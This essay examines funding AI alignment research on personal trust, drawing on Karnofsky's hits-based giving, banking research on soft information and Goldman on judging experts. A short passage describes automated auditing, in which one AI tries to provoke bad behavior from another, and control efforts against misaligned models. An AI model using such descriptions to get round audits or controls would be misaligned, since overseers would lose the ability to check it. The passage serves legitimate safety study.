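# Personal Trust as a Basis for Funding Research That Is Hard to Judge

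## Funding research in a field without agreed standards

Trust-based research funding means awarding grants largely on the funder's confidence in a particular person's competence, judgment or values. That confidence may come from dealing with the person directly or from the word of people the funder knows. Science has long been funded partly this way, and the main argument about such grants today concerns AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Much of that argument is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them.

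Suppose a program officer at a foundation can fund only one of two alignment proposals. One would look for a mathematical definition of what it is for a system to have a goal. The other would develop a way for people to supervise an AI on work that they cannot check themselves. Three reviewers read both proposals. On each, one reviewer finds the idea important, another thinks it rests on a confusion, and the third has no firm view. The officer has never met the researcher who wrote the first proposal. She has known the researcher behind the second for six years, has seen him drop two projects when the results turned bad, and knows that people she respects take their problems to him. Her experience with him may be the best evidence she has, but it may also be why his proposal seems so good to her.

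### What a pre-paradigmatic field lacks

A funder can judge research more easily in an established field. A paper in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, usually proves a familiar type of result, and a trained reader can say what it adds without knowing who wrote it. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, described this kind of agreement in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, meaning past achievements that show them which problems to work on, which methods to use and what a good solution looks like. Before a paradigm exists, rival schools each start from their own foundations. In the study of light before Newton, for example, each school relied on the observations that its own theory explained best. This period ends when one approach solves problems that the other schools also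 consider pressing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a pre-paradigmatic field as one whose practitioners have no shared standards for what counts as evidence, which questions are the right ones, or how to interpret what they observe. The paper applies the idea to disputes over when general AI will arrive, but the definition also suits a funder's purposes well.

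A program officer funding alignment research has no agreed benchmark for judging it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that to score alignment, someone must first write down the "true" objective that the system ought to approximate. People in the field disagree about what that objective is. A popular benchmark also influences which research looks like progress, so a funder who follows the scores adopts the assumptions of whoever wrote the test.

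Peer review helps a funder less in a field without agreed standards, because reviewers apply different ones. In 2025 twelve evaluators, in three groups, advised the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists what each group recommended. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organizations, the main group proposed $46,000 and a group with a special interest in freedom proposed $1,561,000. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the same two groups proposed $1,423,000 and $77,000. These gaps probably overstate the disagreement. The groups had different themes, and the evaluators were estimating the value of each additional dollar, so a group that expected another to fund a project had less reason to add money. Still, the amount recommended for an applicant could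 depend heavily on which group evaluated it.

Reviewers who work only from documents also miss part of the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. McLean noted that many of their ideas "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI labs and shared offices. The sample was small and the interviews ended in February 2024, but the remark helps explain why funders value personal contact with researchers.

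The field also lacks quick feedback. Much alignment research concerns what AI systems will do once their work is too hard for people to follow, and a method that succeeds while researchers can still understand the outputs may fail later. Funders may wait years to find out whether it does, and grantmakers who rarely see how their grants turned out have little to learn from.

### How far the label fits AI safety in 2026

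People in alignment research have called their field pre-paradigmatic for years, often loosely. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress*, an older forum discussion, could find no precise shared meaning for the word and suspected that most people who used it had not read Kuhn. The research group Dovetail gives a workable definition in *Pre-paradigmatic*: alignment researchers have no common set of concepts, theories and methods, although they agree on a cluster of problems for which they want one.

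The most important dissent for funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that more capable AI had made experimental safety work easier by early 2025, and that the main bottlenecks were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. Open Philanthropy had given the best-known defense of trust-based funding, and it now seems to have withdrawn one of that defense's premises.

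Berger's claim is narrower, though. A field can have several productive research programs whose members do not accept one another's standards. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes something close to this, in which three aims share one name: getting systems to do tasks reliably, getting them to act with social good sense, and preventing them from taking over. It cites Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers on the second and third aims tend to cite their own side, but concedes that citations cannot show whether the aims conflict. Others are still trying to build common ground. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) asked the sub-communities to adopt shared terms and venues, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposed rules on basics such as preregistering studies and keeping claims in proportion to evidence. Such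 proposals are only weak evidence that the field is immature, since established sciences argue about preregistration too.

AI safety work has shifted from foundations and strategy toward technical research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events running to June 2026, classifies 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 as foundations and strategy, compared with 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60 percent. The 67 percent figure is unreliable because the first period contains only nine events, and the compiler warns that the counts reflect how thoroughly each period's records were searched. Still, the direction of the shift is hard to doubt, and it matters to funders because people who don't know the researchers can rerun their experiments.

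Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew the most useful map of what researchers can now measure in *Alignment is not solved*, written early in 2026. Three areas, among them scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work too hard for people to check directly), have a common measure called performance gap recovered. Researchers train a strong model using only a weak supervisor, then ask how much of the distance between the two the training closed:

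PGR = (trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the strong model could reach 80, and the trained model gets 75, then training has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and strong model, a share of 0.75. For models already in use, Leike's team relies on automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior from the model under test and a separate AI judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available, and reports large improvements on it over six months in 2025. Automated attacks also measure progress on control, the effort to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned.

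Leike also said the team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no dependable method of grading, despite spending much of 2025 on them. Choosing research directions is one such task. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect the difficulty to last: alignment depends more than capabilities research on getting the concepts right, and a score cannot settle whether they are right.

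The lack of agreed standards reflects a disagreement about whether gains on today's models count toward the problem people are most worried about. No current measurement resolves it. Leike argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* contrasts this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, who still fears that there is too little time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attributes much of the wide variation in experts' views to the fact that nobody knows how difficult the problem is.

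Some proposals are much harder to judge than others. If an applicant offers to lower the rate of bad behavior in automated audits, the program officer can ask an outsider to check the number. She can only partly check her acquaintance's supervision proposal. She could require a PGR score on tasks with known answers, but she would still have to guess whether the method works on tasks without them. The proposal to define a goal gives her nothing to measure.

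### Who pays for the work

Philanthropists are no longer the field's only funders. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, though the comparison covers only itemized grants. Private funding may soon grow a great deal. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the timing to stock market listings by AI companies. Anthropic had listed by late November, when Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

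Coefficient Giving is the largest of the established philanthropic funders. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants. Berger cautioned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to start new organizations takes up scarce staff time. Later news suggests a faster pace. Stan reported a $36 million grant to the safety organization Redwood Research, more than three quarters of the technical total for 2024. Reid (2026), writing about global health in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures were speeding up their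 giving overall.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in funding in the 2025 round it ran for Tallinn. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million, a range that also covers separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

*Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* explains that Longview Philanthropy recommends grants to donors who give more than $1 million a year. Longview also runs its own funds. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, including money for work on nuclear and biological risks. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations. In 2026 Longview began closing the *Emerging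 Challenges Fund*, which was open to any donor and supported work Longview called "legible". That fund had granted a little over $3.5 million in four years.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked at a much smaller scale, often with individuals and brand-new projects. Its parent, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund is also closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, announced that about $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and roughly $0.9 million would help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, under a new team. The old fund's donors had trusted its managers personally, much as the managers trusted researchers. Parikh did not want to hand over the name because the fund's record was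 "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and the new team had yet to earn that reputation.

### What a funder trusts, and on what grounds

When the program officer says that she trusts her acquaintance, she could mean that she trusts the person's competence, judgment or values. Competence is the ability to carry out the work, such as running an experiment properly or finishing a proof. Judgment is the ability to choose well, including what to spend a year on and when to give it up. Values are what the person is working for, and they matter most when the person's interests conflict with the funder's, as when a company offers a grantee far more money to do something the funder thinks harmful. A person can have one of these qualities without the others. A superb engineer may spend years on an unimportant question, and someone who is excellent at choosing problems may care more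 about reputation than safety.

She could also have different grounds for her trust. One ground is acquaintance, meaning direct contact, which the six years gave her. Acquaintance is hard to avoid in a field this small. One reader of Parikh's announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money, and thought this acceptable so long as everyone recognized it. Another ground is vouching, a recommendation from someone the funder already trusts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund formally uses vouching by normally requiring applicants to have a preliminary grant from a "Speculator", one of a set of trusted individuals whom Tallinn or an advisor to the fund has chosen.

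A track record is past work that a stranger could inspect, such as papers, software or a working organization. It can justify a grant to somebody the funder has never met, but newcomers have little past work to show. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger presents MATS as an early bet that succeeded, but he had little reason to say much about failed side projects in a letter about successful bets.

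Defenders of trust-based funding argue that in a field without agreed standards, proposals and panel votes provide little information, so a funder's close knowledge of a researcher's competence, judgment and values is some of the best evidence available. Acting on it lets the funder back strange ideas that a committee would reject, which matters most if a few very large successes will make up for many failures.

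Critics reply that funders without a standard for judging the research also lack one for checking their impressions of the researcher, so they cannot easily tell whether someone is insightful or just familiar to them. Money then stays among people the funders already know, and outsiders never get the chance to show what they could do with it.

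## The argument in Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving essay

Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on a grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. It could instead spend the money on a grant with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, used this choice in an April 2016 essay on what he called hits-based giving. In the essay, which Open Philanthropy put on its blog, he rated the two grants equally, since the risky one also prevents 500 deaths on average:

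0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 500

The example gives a reason not to rule out risky grants, but no reason to prefer them. It also assumes the 10 percent chance is known, but a real funder would have to estimate it. If the true chance were 5 percent, the risky grant would prevent 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one. In a field without agreed standards, the estimate has to come from someone's judgment, and much of Karnofsky's essay is about whose judgment a donor should rely on.

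### The steps of the argument

Karnofsky did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. A funder should aim for the most expected good, and should accept a high chance of failure when the possible success is large enough.
2. A few enormous successes probably account for much of the good that philanthropy does.
3. Those successes often begin as ideas that have little direct evidence behind them, that many experts doubt and that outsiders find hard to follow.
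4. A funder who insists on strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written case will therefore turn many of them down.
5. People with deep knowledge of a field can recognize some of these ideas early, though they cannot pass on everything they know.
6. A funder can find such people and build enough trust to rely on them.
7. The people who know most about a neglected cause and share the funder's values will often be the funder's friends, so excluding friends would cost some of the best grants.

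He concluded that a donor should leave most decisions to a few trusted specialists. He thought these specialists should back strong people with few conditions, sometimes even when personal ties make a grant hard to judge objectively.

Karnofsky gave a good deal of support for the claims about hits and much less for the claim that a funder can find people able to spot them. He admitted that he did not know enough about the donors behind past hits to say confidently what they had done right.

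### What the past hits support

Karnofsky gave three main examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crops for poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, funded the early research behind the combined contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects, which the political scientist Steven Teles argues changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether good or bad. He argued that philanthropists are better suited to long shots than governments or companies because they need neither a profit nor wide public approval. He also wrote that venture capitalists already depend on a few big winners.

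McCormick's funding of the pill comes closest to the kind of personal trust Karnofsky recommended. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an interview for a careers organization that Good Ventures funded, that the activist Margaret Sanger knew of a scientist studying fertility in rabbits and so went to McCormick. The crop research is a weaker precedent for alignment research because plant breeders can measure their results by weighing the harvest.

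Histories of philanthropy favor successes because few people write about grants that came to nothing. Karnofsky acknowledged this survivorship bias in a footnote, but argued that he had not drawn his cases from a huge pool, since someone listing the most prominent donors on each issue beforehand would probably have made a fairly short list that included the donors in his cases. Later in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he made a similar point about the largest foundations, which had too many hits between them to be the lucky few out of an enormous number. This is a fair answer to the claim that the hits were pure luck, but it leaves out how many grants each donor made for every success and how the donors chose them. By 2018 Karnofsky called the case studies "cherry-picked", although they still impressed him.

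Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, set out to count the failures too. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975–2000 and dividing the total good from their largest hits by everything they had spent. If the result was close to that of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, he would accept the case for hits-based giving. He offered $1,500 for the research, later raised to $2,000, and a volunteer took it on. By August 2017 the project had proved unworkable in that form, because most foundations had no public digital grant records and the others' records typically began after 2000. Wildeford also worried that a funder who selects badly is in effect giving at random, a possibility that a list of famous hits cannot rule out.

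### Why Karnofsky declined the usual requirements

Good evidence takes money and sustained effort to produce, so it tends to exist for ideas that others have already funded well, and a donor who demanded it would usually be limited to those ideas. Karnofsky also declined to defer to experts, since changing expert opinion on an important subject would be a strong candidate for a hit. He would still take it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with Open Philanthropy, but where experts disagreed with each other he was willing to choose a side.

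He worried that staff, anticipating the public write-up, would avoid any grant whose case looked too complicated. He gave the example of macroeconomic stabilization, meaning policy to limit booms and slumps, where his team had formed its views over years of discussions that were hard to summarize. Staff still wrote an internal case for a grant, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff turned that document into a public one. The public version would give the main arguments on each side and the most important premises, but Open Philanthropy conceded that these would not always convince someone who did not already trust it.

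Karnofsky applied the test throughout that a principle is probably wrong for hits-based giving if it would systematically discourage the biggest imaginable hits. This test is too simple, because a principle that excludes some hits can still raise a donor's success rate. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals would be hits, and an evidence requirement rejects 4 of them along with 60 of the failures. Of the 36 proposals left, 6 will succeed, which is 17 percent instead of 10. A donor who could afford only 36 grants would do better with the requirement than by picking at random from the original 100. Karnofsky's best answer would be that hits differ enormously in size, so the 4 lost hits may be worth more than the 6 that remain. That could well be true in some fields, but a defender of the test would have to show it for the specific requirement and field.

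### From donor to specialist to grantee

Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to understand the people, literature and organizations around each cause, either by doing the work itself or through a "high-trust relationship" with someone who had. In 2016 he and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant. The long-term aim was for the best-informed staff member to decide strategy in each area, as with Chloe Cockburn in criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard in farm animal welfare. Tuna and Karnofsky would question these specialists closely without requiring them to explain all their thinking, and would question them less as trust grew.

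He wanted few decision-makers because a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but seldom extraordinary. For much the same reason, he preferred to support strong leaders with few or no conditions rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out a plan that Open Philanthropy liked. The donor defers to the specialist, who defers to the grantee, so the people who know most make more of the decisions.

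Karnofsky's ideal grant still involves some checking. A trusted specialist is excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. The idea seems strange to Karnofsky, so he asks how it might fail, and he finds that the specialist has already thought hard about his questions. Such a conversation can expose a careless specialist, but it is less likely to reveal a careful specialist's mistake, because the specialist knows the subject better than the person asking.

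By 2018 Open Philanthropy had set percentages for this arrangement. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he and Tuna wanted to be able to defend half of each program officer's grants, measured in dollars. Another 40 percent only had to seem reasonable enough that they might support the grants if they knew more. For the last 10 percent, the officer could send a short email, and the grant went ahead after 24 hours unless the approvers saw a major risk. Up to half the money could therefore go to grants that had not convinced the approvers. Karnofsky was also interested in giving money to individuals who shared his values and letting them choose the grants, though Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were less keen.

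He trusted staff but took care in choosing them. He considered interviews "incredibly unreliable", so Open Philanthropy often gave job candidates a trial assignment that resembled the real work.

### Friends and conflicts of interest

Program officers with close ties to a field are sometimes friends with many of its best advisers and grantees. Karnofsky wrote in the essay that his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has, had led him to befriend and share a house with people who had similar interests. He spent a lot of time with those whose values and ways of reasoning were closest to his. If he asked friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most, and he might miss one of the handful of grants that might do most of the good. He accepted that such ties greatly raised the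 risk of poor judgment, and he listed five safeguards, but he called the downside of avoiding these situations too strictly "unacceptable". In 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it funded.

The effect of excluding friends depends on what the donor would fund instead. Suppose a donor makes ten grants like the risky one at the start, three of them to friends. If strangers have projects with the same 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, the donor can fund three strangers instead and expect to save just as many lives. If the friends' projects had a 20 percent chance, the switch would save 1,500 fewer lives on average. If they had only a 5 percent chance, and the donor had missed this out of affection, the switch would save 750 more. Karnofsky's conclusion requires friends' projects to be better than the ones that would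 replace them, and showing that some excellent projects come from friends does not establish this.

He had some grounds for thinking they were better, since he sought out friends whom he found valuable as intellectual peers. But he also sought out people who agreed with him about values and how to reason, and people who share a funder's assumptions tend to share the mistakes that follow from them. Short of a ban, a donor can listen to a friend's idea and leave the decision to a colleague who has never met the friend.

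Karnofsky gave a stronger argument for closeness in the 2018 interview. He told Wiblin and Harris that much of the most valuable information about a field concerns who is good at their work and who is not, and that people share it only with someone they trust. If so, a relationship can give the funder evidence they would not otherwise have. He also said that almost everyone who advises a philanthropist may want money some day, so criticism is hard to get. He saw a "huge tension" between being close to grantees and holding them to account, and wished he had more to say about how to resolve it.

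### Whose judgment Karnofsky came to trust

Karnofsky had once been much more suspicious of insiders. In *True Experts?*, which GiveWell published in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator, he complained that he had no way to tell whether philanthropy's respected experts were true experts or an old boys' club.

In the longer Open Philanthropy document of 2016, Karnofsky recalled that he at first felt unqualified to judge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) ideas about AI risk, so he looked at who supported them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He guessed that computer scientists had strong objections but weren't bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI, and they gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject and did not necessarily have concrete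 reasons to dismiss it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about these risks, the objections Karnofsky expected did not appear, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

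This is some of the best evidence in his 2016 writings for relying on people without the usual credentials, because contact with outsiders could have confirmed his guess about them but showed that it was wrong. His reasons for trusting the wider effective altruism community were more mixed. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he thought the community's excitement about a cause had become a better guide to what he would find promising after more investigation. That measures how well the community agreed with Karnofsky, and both could be wrong. Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, compared the movement to a three-year-old who knew that she earned stickers for good behavior and covered her whole chart with them. The comparison fits this evidence better than it fits what Karnofsky learned about AI researchers, which contradicted his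 prediction.

He had worried about something similar in his earlier years, when he suspected he was overrating people who seemed to "speak my language" but accomplished little. He tried to become more like people with solid achievements, but by 2016 he had decided that accomplished people were often too busy to think carefully about questions outside their work. He considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had much stronger ties to the community than he did and led Open Philanthropy's grants to support its growth.

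Open Philanthropy trusted this community on the importance of AI risk but relied on technical experts to choose which research to fund. It had helped fund a 2015 grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, in which a panel of experts selected the winners. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had had to choose the grantees. He thought AI researchers were the best judges of which technical problems looked tractable and which researchers had impressive records. He counted his organization's connections as an advantage but listed the "echo chamber" among his reservations. To look beyond it, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find critics, and 25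 took part. They were less skeptical than he had expected, though a few prominent researchers who he suspected had strong doubts declined to talk.

The bet on AI also depended on a probability similar to the one in Karnofsky's example. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had defined the term as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He could not publish everything important behind the estimate, so readers had to take part of it on trust.

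### Telling good judgment from arrogance before the results arrive

When hits are rare, it is hard to tell from a funder's results whether it trusts the right people. Suppose each grant from a skilled donor has a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit, and each grant from an unskilled donor has a 5 percent chance. After 20 independent grants, the skilled donor has a 12 percent chance of no hits, and the unskilled donor has a 64 percent chance of at least one. The unskilled donor is also more likely to have exactly one hit (38 percent against 27). Real records are even harder to interpret, because people disagree about what counts as a hit and because Karnofsky estimates that philanthropy takes between 5 and 20 years to show its effects.

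Karnofsky expected his approach to look arrogant from outside, and he thought there was a real risk that it would be arrogant, by which he meant overconfident after too little investigation. But he held that an observer could distinguish arrogance from a hits-based approach by how a funder behaves. In the Open Philanthropy essay, he associated arrogance with certainty, belittling other people's causes and jumping to conclusions. In his account, funders with what he called a hits-based mentality admit their doubts and work hard to learn the case against their ideas. They also keep to ordinary ethics, however sure they are of the cause. He thought arrogance did most damage when people decided that the end justified deception or coercion.

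The distinction is useful because an outsider can look for this behavior long before any grant pays off. It would help identify a reckless or dishonest funder, but a modest, diligent and honest funder could meet the whole standard and still have poor taste in researchers.

Berger, who now leads the organization, has since changed his view of where the best grants lie. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in late 2025, he recalled expecting them to be either well-tested programs that give quick feedback or long shots with a huge upside. He has come to think that grants between these extremes, such as those for policy advocacy and scientific research, can do just as well. One early Open Philanthropy grant allowed Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who volunteered for a movement to get more homes built, to organize full time. Hanlon went on to found California YIMBY, which helped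 win a state law in 2025 allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transit. About ten years after the grant, there was a result that anyone could check. Berger still held that the potential upside of long shots can more than make up for learning little along the way, especially when a grant is meant to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

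## How knowing a person becomes evidence about their research

Karnofsky wanted donors to rely on specialists who know more about the people in their field than they can write down. Economists who study banks call this kind of knowledge soft information. They can test its value more easily than a philanthropist can, because a bank usually finds out within a few years whether a borrower repaid.

### What a loan officer knows about a borrower

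Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, compared how well large and small organizations learn about investments and divide money among them. In a 2000 draft, Stein defined soft information as information that only the person who produced it can directly verify. A loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company may come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. That belief might justify a loan without collateral, but the officer cannot prove it in a report to head office. For a mortgage, the officer can forward the applicant's tax returns. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe such hard information as quantitative and easy to store, with a meaning that does not depend on how it was collected.

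Stein's argument is mainly about incentives. Suppose a loan officer in Little Rock spends months learning about local firms, and head office then moves the money to Tulsa. His work is wasted because he cannot pass on what he learned, and an officer who expects this will learn less. If he knows he will have money to lend, he has more reason to learn, but the bank then cannot shift funds when Tulsa has the better borrowers. Stein also predicted that when officers struggle to document what they know, those in a large hierarchy will write too many reports and learn too little. He gave an example from universities, where a department chair who has already decided to offer someone tenure still collects outside letters. The chair may learn nothing new from the letters, but they help to persuade a dean.

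A foundation's program officer is in much the same position as the loan officer. When Open Philanthropy let officers commit a tenth of their money based on a short email, it gave them a reason to learn things they could not document.

The banking evidence fits Stein's account fairly well. In the studies Stein reviewed, large banks that bought small ones cut lending to small businesses, and other local banks picked up many of the dropped loans. This suggests that the merged banks were giving up good customers, though it does not prove that lost soft information was the cause.

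Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the relationship. They used records from BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, to see what happened to clients when their loan officer was away. A client's chance of getting a new loan fell by about a fifth, and clients in good standing became about 22 percent more likely to fall behind on payments.

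The effect depended heavily on why the officer was absent. Officers who fell seriously ill had no chance to brief a replacement, and their clients lost access to credit. The loss was sharp for small borrowers and those with low credit scores, and almost zero for large borrowers and those with high scores. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice and wanted to protect their reputations, and their clients' access to credit did not fall. Colleagues can apparently pass on a good deal of soft information if they have the time and a reason to do it.

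Some of the effect may have nothing to do with information. Clients may have repaid out of loyalty to their officer, and officers may have lent to friends. Drexler and Schoar could not fully rule out favoritism, but they found that borrowers already in default lost access to new credit only when the bank had dismissed the officer. They suspected that some of the dismissed officers had used their close relationships with long-term clients to hide their own bad decisions, renewing loans to clients who were failing.

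Other studies support the idea that soft information helps predict default. Chang, Liao and colleagues (2009), in *Information from Relationship Lending*, found that a Chinese bank's internal ratings made default predictions much more accurate, although those ratings also included hard information. *The Relevance of Soft Information for Predicting Small Business Credit Default* (2015) reports that soft information is worth more relative to hard information when outsiders can learn less about the borrower. The lender's gain was moderate after subtracting the costs of collecting soft information.

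Information can also become harder over time. Stein cited a finding that the average distance between small American firms and their banks grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 in the 1990s, probably because lenders could learn more from records. Economists still disagree about how far this can go (Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro 2016). Alignment research has changed in a similar way where researchers have found measures that outsiders can check. In the rest of the field, a funder has no equivalent of a loan default to show whether her impression of someone was right.

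### How a novice can judge an expert

A funder who cannot evaluate a proposal can still have reasons to believe that its author can. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined this possibility for a novice who hears two experts disagree and knows too little to tell who is right. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman answered that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He listed five possible sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

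The arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence of greater knowledge, but Goldman warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression. The program officer in the earlier example has better evidence than a single debate provides, because she has seen her acquaintance give up two projects when the results turned bad, which would have been hard to fake.

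A novice can more easily learn about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect. Researchers who depend on the same funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice will not discover this by consulting more of them.

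Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but on the day anyone outdoors can see whether it was right. Someone who is repeatedly right about such claims probably knows something other people do not. The novice can then extend some trust to the people that expert trained or recommends. Such vouching needs to start from somebody whose success a novice could confirm, but in alignment research a funder can seldom confirm that someone chose the right research direction.

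Program officers are not complete novices, so they can rate researchers by comparing the researchers' opinions with their own. Goldman contrasts the novice with a scientist who rates colleagues this way, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. It works if the rater's own opinions are good. A program officer who uses it in a field without agreed standards will give high marks to people who share her mistakes, as Karnofsky may have done when he came to trust a community that increasingly agreed with him.

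Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most useful part of his account for a funder who collects recommendations. Suppose Ana would call a research idea promising with probability 0.8 if it is, and with probability 0.4 if it is not. Her approval doubles the odds in its favor, since 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. If Ben then approves as well, the funder should multiply the odds again by

P(Ben approves, given that Ana does and the idea is promising) ÷ P(Ben approves, given that Ana does and the idea is not promising)

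If Ben repeats whatever Ana says, he is certain to agree whether she is right or wrong, so his approval adds no evidence. The same is true if he agrees with her 80 percent of the time regardless of whether she is right. If he checks for himself, and would agree with her 90 percent of the time when she is right but only 30 percent when she is wrong, his approval triples the odds that the idea is promising. Starting from even odds, Ana's word alone raises the chance that the idea is promising to 67 percent, and Ben's independent approval raises it to 86 percent.

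In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence in at least one way. If Ben chose to follow Ana after comparing her with several rivals, his choice is evidence that she is reliable. A funder who has not already taken this into account should give it some weight, but the evidence is about Ana in general and adds hardly anything more about this particular idea.

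### Combining a proposal with an impression

A simple Bayesian model, which updates a starting belief in proportion to the quality of new evidence, shows how much a funder should rely on knowing a researcher. Suppose researchers' ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that about 16 percent have an ability above 1. The funder cannot see ability directly, but she can score a proposal, and her score equals the researcher's true ability plus a random error. If she knows the researcher, she also has an impression of them, which equals their true ability plus a separate random error.

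She should weight each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Before she sees anything, her best guess is the average of 0, and this guess has a precision of 1. Her estimate for someone she knows is therefore

estimate = (proposal precision × proposal score + impression precision × impression score) ÷ (1 + proposal precision + impression precision)

Suppose that in a field where proposals are hard to judge, the proposal's error has a variance of 9 and the impression's error has a variance of 1. Their precisions are 0.11 and 1, and adding the prior's precision of 1 gives a denominator of 2.11. The proposal gets a weight of 0.11 ÷ 2.11, or about 0.05, and the impression gets about 0.47. The remaining 0.47 goes to the average of 0, which pulls every estimate toward 0.

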